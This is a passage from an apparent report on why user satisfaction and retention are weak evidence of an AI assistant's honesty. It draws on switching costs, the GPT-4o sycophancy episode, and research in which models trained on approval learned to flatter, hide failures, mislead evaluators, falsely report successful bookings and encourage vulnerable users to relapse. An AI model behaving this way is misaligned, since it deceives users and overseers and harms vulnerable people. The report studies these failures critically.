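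## Switching costs, habit and attachment: why users stay

Some users notice that an assistant has misled them, don't make excuses for it, and keep using it. The argument's fourth premise, that dissatisfied users leave, depends partly on how much trouble it is to leave.

### The stay-or-leave rule

A switching cost is the money, effort, lost data or lost familiarity that a user bears on moving to a rival product. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, explain that these costs can tie customers to an early choice even after another supplier has become better. In the simplest version, a user stays as long as

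$$V + s \ge R$$

where *V* is what the user thinks the assistant is worth, *R* is what they think the best rival is worth, and *s* is the switching cost.

Suppose a user values their current assistant at 10 and a rival at 9, and their switching cost is 4. They will stay until they value their assistant at less than 5, half the original value. Until then, the company's retention figures won't show that anything is wrong.

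With many users, the effect is less abrupt. Suppose 1,000 people all value the assistant at 10 and the rival at 9, but their switching costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. If the assistant's value drops to 7 for everyone, only the quarter with switching costs below 2 will leave. Retention is then 75%, and all 750 who stayed think the rival is better.

Switching costs also weaken the threat of lost business that is supposed to keep sellers honest. In the earlier example, a company gained from neglecting accuracy if fewer than 2% of users noticed and left. If 6% notice but three-quarters of those find it too much trouble to switch, only 1.5% leave, and the company still gains.

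By the same rule, all 1,000 people leave if a rival releases a model worth 20, even though their old assistant is as honest as before.

### What it costs to leave an assistant

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users and points out that conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files all make switching harder. One person interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who use several AI models, kept using Gemini for hobbies because it already had information about their passion for birds. They could have spent "a whole day taming Claude", but found the idea too annoying. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that switching becomes psychologically as well as practically harder when an assistant's memory holds intimate disclosures.

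Users also learn how to get good results from a particular assistant, and some of that skill is useless elsewhere. Many people can't switch on their own because someone else chose the product. Zou found that only 28% of paid Copilot plans were personal purchases, and employers or schools provided the rest. Annual plans add a switching cost that shrinks as the plan nears its end. Someone with six months left on a prepaid plan who switches to a $20-a-month rival pays $120 they could have avoided by waiting.

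In March 2026, two companies made it easier for new users to bring their stored memory with them. Anthropic's tool is a prompt (Willison, 2026). The user pastes it into their old assistant, which lists what it has stored about them, and then pastes the list into Claude. Anthropic advertises that this takes less than a minute. But its *Import and export your memory from Claude* warns that the feature is experimental and that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work, so the details about the birds might be lost.

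Google's tool uses a similar prompt and can also import a user's entire chat history. It was not available at first in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area, and it excludes business accounts and anyone under 18 (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). Google later brought it to the UK.

| Cost of leaving | What the user gives up | Whether an import tool helps |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Facts and preferences the assistant has saved | Mostly, if the old assistant lists everything |
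| Learned habits | Knowing which requests work well | No |
| Workplace integrations | Links to the employer's files and software | No |
| Annual plan | The months already paid for | No |

If stored memory made up 3 of the 4 units of switching cost in the first example, importing it perfectly would reduce the cost to 1. The user would then leave once the assistant's value fell below 8 instead of 5, so a smaller drop in value would be enough to lower retention.

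It is unclear how far the tools have had this effect. When Zou ran the survey in June 2026, habit was still a fairly strong reason for people's choice of assistant. People who mainly used Claude gave habit the lowest average rating of any group, 3.3 out of 5. But there is no matching survey from before March to compare these results with.

### Preference or inertia

Someone who values an assistant at 10 and can switch for free will stay when the rival is worth 9 to them. Someone who values the assistant at 6 but faces a switching cost of 4 will also stay. Both users count equally toward retention, although only the first prefers the assistant.

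To separate preference from inertia, economists compare people who have the same options but different switching costs. New customers are useful for this because they have no current product to switch from. Suppose that after an update, the share of newcomers who pick an assistant over its rival falls from 60% to 40%, but 95% of existing users stay. Inertia is one likely explanation. Another is that the assistant suits its existing users unusually well, since they chose it in the first place.

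An experiment can tell these explanations apart. A researcher could offer a random half of the existing users help with moving, such as a complete transfer of their data and a free month with the rival. If 15% of that half left, compared with 5% of the others, then switching costs had been holding back about one user in ten. (The free month would have to be long enough to try the rival, but not so generous that people moved just to save money.)

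Questions about price are less informative. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% would keep their plan, 22% would downgrade, 20% would move to a competitor and 15% would give up AI tools. On a $20 plan, those who would stay are saying they would pay at least another $5 a month. Their answers don't show how much of that willingness comes from ChatGPT's quality and how much from the inconvenience of leaving.

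Awan and colleagues also found that people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.82 among those who had started with another tool. They suggest that people become anchored to whatever they use first. But people who started with another tool can compare ChatGPT with it, so their lower rating could be better informed.

Inertia is a weaker explanation for why people keep using an assistant if they already use several. They have accounts, habits and some stored memory with each, so they can easily send the next question to a different one, and their choice is better evidence of what they prefer. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82% of respondents used at least two assistants and 53% used at least three. The researchers concluded that switching costs are negligible, but they had recruited mostly from technology forums, where people enjoy trying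 new tools.

Zou weighted the American survey to represent AI users in general and found that four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different tasks. These people seem to choose with some care. Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users overall but handled a third of coding tasks, which would be unlikely if people stayed with one product out of habit.

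However, retention is a poor measure of dissatisfaction among these users. Someone who moves their tax questions from ChatGPT to Claude after a bad answer, but still asks ChatGPT for recipes, remains an active user of both. OpenAI would need to know what share of the person's tasks it had lost, but it can't see what they do on Claude.

### Customers who didn't know they were customers

People can even keep paying for a product without knowing they have it. *Federal Trade Commission v. Inc21.com Corp* (Alsup, 2010), a federal ruling in California, describes a group of companies that sold online business listings and other internet services and put the charges on customers' phone bills. The companies collected more than $37 million from 2004 to the start of 2010.

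The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, hired an expert to survey 1,087 of these customers. Nearly 97% said they had never agreed to buy the product. About 96% said they had received no service, and only 5% knew they were being charged.

The companies' lawyers argued that customers might have forgotten the purchase, or might have taken "Internet services" to mean internet access. Judge Alsup replied that people could say they didn't know or didn't remember, and that each question named the product. Interviewers struggled to reach customers of an online fax service, largely because 58% of the phone numbers were disconnected, but the results for the other four products were almost identical.

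Inc21 billed about 20,000 customers a month for its main listing service, which could have made the service look popular. But only 2% to 5% of listing customers had ever tried to edit their page, and in nearly four years the systems administrator received between 10 and 20 requests to update one.

Inc21 was a fraud, whereas most people who pay for an AI assistant know they are paying for it. But subscriptions that renew automatically also bring in money from people who have forgotten about them or keep meaning to cancel. A company that measures retention by activity avoids treating those payments as evidence of continued use.

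### Wanting without liking

Activity can also mislead. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but someone can crave a cigarette that they will barely enjoy. Ratings are closer to measuring liking, and retention to measuring wanting.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tracked both over time. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make some versions seek a relationship with the user and others avoid one. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotion and talked as if they had personal experiences.

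In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month, people who used these versions reported feeling sadder, by about 6 points on average, when the conversations ended, and this difference grew. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. They didn't find these versions any more helpful, and Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to their emotional or social health.

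For 45% of individual participants, wanting and liking rose together, as they would with any good product. But 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. The relationship-seeking versions added only about one person to this group for every 23 users, so most of the group would probably have shown the same pattern with a more reserved chatbot.

The experiment can't show whether people would have come back by choice, because they had signed up for daily sessions. It also measured wanting mainly by sadness at the end of conversations, which rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Even so, people became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions, which implied experiences that a chatbot hasn't had, than to the versions that didn't. If attachment were a sign of honesty, one would expect people to be less attached to the versions that implied those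 experiences.

Some products try to make users want to stay just as they decide to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied six companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. They had a language model play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave none.

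They then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 people, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and could stay for up to ten minutes more. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Further messages sent, on average | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
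|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.6 | 43 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 48 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 60 |
| Begs the user not to abandon it | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 74 |

Every manipulative tactic increased engagement, but none did so by making the conversation more enjoyable. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, people wrote back out of curiosity. Others wrote back out of anger or politeness. Of 250 people who kept talking after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

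The fourth premise holds up well for the cruder tactics, since people who read a reply that pleaded with them or described grabbing their arm were much more inclined to quit. It fails for the reply that promised one more thing. Readers recognised that reply as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they were no more likely to say they would leave, and it kept people talking longest. They were reacting to a single message from an app they didn't really use, so a user who faced the same tactic every evening might tire of it.

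General-purpose assistants are not companion apps, but a company can make a product that people use more than they would like without intending to manipulate them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the problem to a party where a guest empties a bowl of crisps. The host might refill it, thinking the guest loves crisps, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

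Their model describes someone consuming one item after another on an online platform. While the user is interested, each item is worth *v* on average and uses up time worth *W*. After each item, there is a probability *q* that they are still interested. There is also a probability *p* that an item makes them continue on impulse, whether or not they still want to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness". The expected length of a session, *T*, and the user's expected net benefit, *S*, are

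$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session the user wants, and the second covers the part when they can't stop. If *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, the wanted part lasts five items on average and has a net benefit of 5. The table shows the effect of making the content more moreish.

| Chance that an item triggers an impulse (*p*) | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
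|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

If a company chose whichever version produced the longest sessions, it would keep increasing *p* until its users got nothing out of the product. If it then increased *p* slightly more, they would all quit at once, even though engagement had risen at every step until then. But sessions also grow longer when the content improves. If *p* is 0 and *q* rises to 0.9, the user again consumes ten items, this time with a net benefit of 10. The company can't tell from session length whether *p* or *q* has risen.

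The model fits a feed of short videos better than an assistant, which usually waits for the user to type something, though an assistant that ends each answer by offering to do one more thing is closer to a feed. The model also assumes that users know roughly how much they gain from a typical visit, and a misled user may not. Suppose *p* is five-sixths and the user believes each item is worth 2, but false or useless advice has reduced its real value to 1.5. They keep coming back because they think they are breaking even, but each session leaves them worse off by 2.5.

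### The retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, often under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company brought the old model back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) says that some users wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The company retired the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026.

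GPT-4o had a reputation for pleasing people, even apart from the April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew. That reputation might suggest that its defenders were dependent on flattery. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets its defenders' protest as grief over a lost attachment, not as a rational judgment about what the newer model could do.

But the protesters had different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in 27% of them. Other users had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it, so OpenAI imposed a switching cost on them when it removed the model without warning. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined about 57,000 posts and found that roughly 10% were mainly about users' rights and how companies should govern AI.

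OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day by January 2026. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. The percentage understates the model's appeal, because only paying users could choose it. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. These users also had to select GPT-4o deliberately, so inertia can't explain their choice as it might explain staying with the default.

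For the same reason, the shift to newer models doesn't show that everyone else preferred them. OpenAI had chosen the newer models for most people, many of whom may never have opened the model menu.

The protest shows that users' devotion is poor evidence that an assistant is honest, since GPT-4o was the model that sided with people in the imagined disputes that Cheng and colleagues used. It doesn't show that GPT-4o misled the people who defended it, because someone can enjoy a warm manner and still get accurate answers.

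## What happens when an assistant is trained or selected on user approval

OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and chose between versions partly by how users reacted in tests. The argument's fifth premise, that nobody has shaped the assistant to score well on these metrics, was therefore false for GPT-4o, which many users defended. It is probably false for most popular assistants, since A/B testing is standard in the industry. How much this matters depends on how strongly a company optimises for approval and on what its users approve of.

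### How optimisation weakens the evidence

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. In the earlier likelihood-ratio example, 90% of honest assistants and 80% of misleading ones got high scores. Suppose developers keep adjusting the low scorers until 99% of both kinds score high. Some developers will fix real faults and others will make faults harder to see, but the scores will look the same. The likelihood ratio falls from 1.125 to 1, so a high score is no longer evidence of honesty.

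A company can end up releasing a misleading assistant just by choosing the version users rate highest. Suppose it builds five versions. Four are honest and please 80% of users. The fifth misleads users in 10% of conversations without anyone noticing. Those answers please 85% of users and its other answers please 80%, so its overall score is 80.5%. If the company picked a version at random, it would have a 20% chance of releasing the misleading one. If it collects 10,000 ratings for each version and releases the top scorer, the chance is about 57%. With 500,000 ratings each, it is close to 100%. More ratings make the misleading version more likely to be released because they make its small lead easier to detect.

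Training involves much more selection than this. Meta's training run on heart emojis, for example, made about 10,000 updates with 128 examples in each. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such selection makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts where the user holds a false belief, and one of the methods they analyse is best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. Let *g* be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let *U* be the share of the model's possible answers that score no higher than this one. Best-of-N sampling then changes the rate of agreement by

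$$N \operatorname{Cov}\left(g,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

The change is positive if agreeing answers tend to be near the top of the ranking. As *N* grows, the power *N* − 1 gives almost all the weight to the highest-scoring answers, so the average score of agreeing answers matters less.

An invented example shows how this can surprise a developer. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. The agreeing answers get a high score 30% of the time and a low score 70% of the time. The corrections get a high score 20% of the time, a medium score 75% of the time and a low score 5% of the time. Corrections score better on average, but an agreeing answer is more likely to get a high score.

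| Answers to choose from (N) | Share of chosen answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 4 | 17% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 100 | 27% |

Picking the higher-scoring of two answers mostly removes low-scoring ones, most of which agree with the user. The best of ten is nearly always a high-scoring answer, and high-scoring answers agree with the user more often than the model's answers do overall. A developer who tried only light selection would conclude that selection reduced sycophancy.

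Selection can also make a model more honest, if the highest-scoring answers are mostly corrections. If a model hardly ever agrees with false beliefs, there is almost no such agreement for selection to amplify. Shapira and colleagues attribute the direction of the effect to whether the people who supply the preferences favour agreement. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreeing answers higher, and the size of that advantage predicted which way the assistant's behaviour would move.

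### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI wrote a week later that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

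Before the release, the new model did well in offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions without users. It also did well in A/B tests, where the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about changes in tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, but its pre-release tests didn't check for sycophancy.

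The company therefore had to choose between trusting good scores and acting on a few experts' vague unease. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

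OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to its expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. These changes reduce the influence of satisfaction metrics on release decisions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That would help with errors that users eventually discover, but less with ordinary flattery, which people in the three-week experiment described earlier still rated as more helpful at the end.

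The thumbs ratings may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the standing instructions at launch had unintended effects. It also quotes the company's head of model behaviour, who said OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates these causes.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, attributes the episode to an error in training and evaluation, and rejects the theory that OpenAI was deliberately trying to increase engagement. When training uses several rewards, it tends to increase whichever is easiest to increase, and Lambert thinks the thumbs reward was probably too easy. People click thumbs-down in frustration, but it is less clear who regularly clicks thumbs-up, or why. Lambert also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects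 that sycophancy arises when the person who rates an answer also wrote the prompt. A user who has just described their own business plan, unlike a paid rater, has a stake in the verdict.

### Return rates and the later use of user signals

Retention had also counted in the model's favour, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT. Engineers had built many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them to the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of these, a version known internally as HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

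HH's success doesn't prove that users were rewarding flattery. The engineers had also tried to make GPT-4o better at science and coding, and had worked on its memory, so people may have come back for those improvements. But the metric is still weak, because a version can win on its real merits even if it also introduces a new fault.

Public complaints from users did expose the problem. As soon as everyone had HH, people complained that it was calling them geniuses. One user mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. In these complaints, users could describe the fault, which they can't do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating or a return visit.

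They worked less well against milder flattery. OpenAI withdrew HH after a few days and went back to GG, a version from late March, because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG again became the default for hundreds of millions of people, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates, which included GG, as too sycophantic. Any A/B test that used GG as its baseline would then have compared new versions with a model that was already too agreeable.

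In August 2025, OpenAI said that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. Its new model, GPT-5, was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. If he was right about the cause, engagement got worse because the assistant had become safer.

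OpenAI kept using ratings. According to a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Magzter, Altman wrote a 2025 memo calling for "better use of user signals", including one-click feedback. The article also reports that these signals had significantly increased the number of daily users, and that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst of their side effects.

Evidence from the following year partly supports Altman. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, published in October 2026, reports OpenAI's figure that GPT-5 was more than two-thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor. University researchers found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit lab Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions. So a company can apparently keep using user signals while making its assistant less sycophantic.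 However, this evidence comes from tests designed to detect the problem, and GPT-4o's ratings had shown no sign of it.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Flattery is at least visible to the person receiving it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is a theoretical study of what happens when people rate work they can't fully see. For example, a ChatGPT user may give an answer a thumbs-up without opening the web pages it draws on.

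Suppose two assistants do the same kind of task, and raters score each result 1 if it looks like a success and 0 if it looks like a failure. The honest assistant succeeds in 70% of cases and reports every failure. The concealing assistant succeeds in 60% of cases and makes its failures look like successes in another 35%.

| | Honest assistant | Concealing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 70% | 60% |
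| Failures that look like successes | 0% | 35% |
| Visible failures | 30% | 5% |
| Average rating | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Average overestimate by raters | 0 | 0.35 |

Training on these ratings would favour the concealing assistant, even though it does the job worse. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that an assistant gets a higher rating than a reference assistant and leads raters to overestimate its work by more than they overestimate the reference assistant's. It is also deception in this report's sense, because training would reward the assistant for causing a false belief.

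General suspicion wouldn't help the raters. If they marked down every apparent success by a fifth, the concealing assistant would still score higher than the honest one, 0.76 to 0.56. They would need to know how each assistant behaves. A rater who knew that only 60 of the concealing assistant's 95 apparent successes were real could mark each one down to 0.63, giving that assistant an accurate average rating of 0.60. Alternatively, the raters could look for individual hidden failures and give those 0, but they would have to find more than 71% of them for the honest assistant to score higher.

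Raters' suspicion helps more when hiding a failure leaves a trace. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. A successful installation produces a message and a failed one produces an error, but the assistant can suppress the error, which leaves the log blank. A blank log could also mean that the assistant never tried. Training teaches the assistant to suppress errors if raters usually assume that it never tried, but not if they are suspicious enough.

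But too much suspicion from raters creates another problem, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. If a successful installation normally leaves the log blank but raters distrust blank logs, the assistant learns to produce long, tedious logs to prove it did the work. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's results, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

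Their main theorem applies when training on partial observations favours an assistant that is not truly the best over one that is. Compared with the rejected assistant, the favoured one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who choose between answers according to a standard formula. It doesn't establish how often real training goes wrong in this way.

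Lang and colleagues also tried training that accounted for what the raters could see and what they believed about what they couldn't. This method produced the best behaviour in three of four simple simulations where ordinary training had failed. To use it in practice, a developer would have to know what raters believe, and sometimes even unlimited ratings don't contain enough information to identify the best behaviour.

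### Experiments on training for approval

Two experiments from 2024 tested whether training on approval produces misleading answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged answers that small language models gave before and after such training. Thirty-five experienced readers were shown a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with its argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by the model worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

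After training, people approved the models' answers more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. The main change was in how people judged wrong answers. The table gives approval rates for questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The last column gives the highest possible likelihood ratio of an approval, calculated from those rates by assuming that people approved every correct answer.

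| Task | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers that people approved | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 2.4, then 1.5 |
| Questions, trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 2.1, then 1.4 |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6%, then 47.9% | 3.4, then 2.1 |

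Approval was never strong evidence that an answer was correct, and training on approval made it weaker evidence. The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tend to write. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator had written but only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program.

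Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. That suggests the approval signal caused the problem, rather than training in general. In the programming task, the researchers approximated approval by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests. Passing these tests predicted people's judgments almost as well as one person's judgments predicted another's. The models were much weaker than current ones, and people with more time would have caught more errors. But users of an assistant often spend less than three minutes checking an answer.

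In the other experiment, only a few users rewarded bad answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but 2% gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The chatbot learned to recognise that 2% from what they had said about themselves and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

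This change would have looked like an improvement on satisfaction metrics. If all the vulnerable users went from a thumbs-down to a thumbs-up and nobody else's rating changed, average satisfaction would rise by two points. Standard sycophancy tests would probably have failed to detect the problem too, because the trained chatbot scored about the same on them as the original. The sycophancy test OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update could have the same weakness if a model flatters only some of its users.

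In another setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped claiming false successes and instead began to talk users out of the trip. The filter worked better in some other settings. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data.

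The researchers did not run the experiment on real users, partly because encouraging people's drug use would have been unethical. They also chose settings where they expected problems. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce an assistant that identifies and exploits a small group of vulnerable users if the ratings reward it, but it does not show how often real ratings reward this behavior.

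### What happened with real users at Meta

A year later, Han and colleagues trained on ratings from real users, the hearts they gave to Meta AI's messages. They built three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight of the hearts reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test. Users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version with a moderate weight than to the baseline, and 28% more to the version with a heavier weight.

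Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, and the heavier weight reduced helpfulness more. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When the researchers optimised too hard, the model began signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation. The sign-off shows how an assistant can earn approval without doing anything useful, though it isn't misleading. The reward also discouraged some proper refusals, since people seldom give a heart to an assistant that has just refused them.

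The hearts model predicted user approval very accurately. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's assistant that had not been trained on hearts, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts during A/B tests. But a company that relied on the model alone would learn very little about whether an assistant was honest. Han and colleagues suggest using it to block releases that users would like less, but only alongside checks of factual accuracy, helpfulness and safety. They warn that using it alone would mainly reward a positive tone.

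### One signal among many

Companies can reply that user approval is only one of many signals they train on. Ratings also contain information that developers can't easily get elsewhere. OpenAI points out in its account of the GPT-4o update that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Meta's data support this. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of thumbs-down a person gave on their first day was associated with 7% lower odds that they were still active in the second week.

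Ratings are useful, and training on them needn't make an assistant misleading. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness mostly went together, and that training with a moderate weight on hearts increased them with little loss of helpfulness. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested had little effect on how common distorting replies were.

But bad ratings are stronger evidence than good ones even before training, and training increases the difference. In the example of the two assistants, suppose people give a thumbs-down to every failure they can see. If a company replaced the honest assistant with the concealing one, thumbs-down ratings would fall from 30% of cases to 5%, while real failures would rise from 30% to 40%. Each remaining thumbs-down would still mark a real failure.

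The GPT-4o update went wrong even though users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were only one of several reward signals. Other signals help if they penalise the misleading answers that users rate highly. For code, a developer can run the program and lower the reward when it fails, whatever the user thought of it. A comparable check is much harder to find for vague praise of a weak business plan, and the founder who receives the praise is often the only person who rates it.

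## What consumer protection law accepts as proof

When regulators accuse a company of misleading the public, it often replies that its customers are happy, come back and seldom complain. American courts have given this argument little weight, for reasons that also apply to an AI assistant's ratings and retention.

### The American test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) still applies the three-part test for deception that it set out in a 1983 policy statement. First, a company must have made a representation, left something out or used some other practice. Second, this must be likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect consumers' decisions about the product. Advertising a flat as cheap without mentioning that the rent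 doubles after six months would meet all three conditions.

Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, notes that under longstanding FTC precedent a company's motive is irrelevant. The agent's intentions don't matter either, because the tenant's rent doubles even if the agent simply forgot the clause. In law, "deceptive" therefore means roughly what "misleading" has meant in earlier sections, and isn't limited to intentional deception.

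The FTC only has to show that a practice was likely to mislead, not that it actually deceived anyone, so it can act before many people are harmed. If it had to wait for victims to come forward, it would have the most trouble stopping companies whose customers never found out they had been deceived.

Spencer Fane also notes that misleading even a small share of consumers can be enough for deception, and that deception cases don't involve weighing harm against benefits. A company therefore can't excuse misleading some customers by showing that others were satisfied.

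### A baldness remedy with loyal customers

In the 1980s, Pantron I Corporation sold the Helsinki Formula, a shampoo and conditioner that supposedly stopped hair loss and regrew hair. A three-month supply had a list price of $49.95 and came with a money-back guarantee. The FTC sued in 1988, and Pantron defended itself with what amounted to satisfaction and retention metrics.

The company had surveyed 579 customers. Of those who had used the product for less than two months, 29.4% reported good results, compared with 70% of those who had used it for six months or more. More than half of its orders came from repeat buyers. It had received very few written complaints, and less than 3% of customers had asked for a refund.

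The FTC's case rested on doctors' testimony and controlled research. In the most important trial, 68 men used polysorbate 60, one of the supposed active ingredients, and 73 used a placebo. Nearly a quarter of the men in each group reported new hair. Men who used the ingredient were therefore about as likely to report new hair as men who didn't, so the likelihood ratio of such a report is about 1.

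Pantron's statistician objected that such a small trial had a 40% chance of missing a real effect. The doctors replied, in effect, with Bayes' rule. They could think of no plausible way for the product to work, so even an imperfect trial was enough to confirm what they expected. If they had initially given the product a 5% chance of working, and a trial of a useless product would correctly find no effect 95% of the time, this trial's negative result would lower that chance to about 2%.

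The trial judge nevertheless let Pantron keep saying that the product worked to some extent for some people, because the FTC hadn't shown that it was "wholly ineffective". The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Pantron I Corporation* (1994). The judges accepted that some users did lose less hair, perhaps because regular massage stimulates the scalp, and remarked that vegetable oil would probably have worked as well. But they ruled that a company misleads buyers if it calls a product effective when the product has only a placebo effect.

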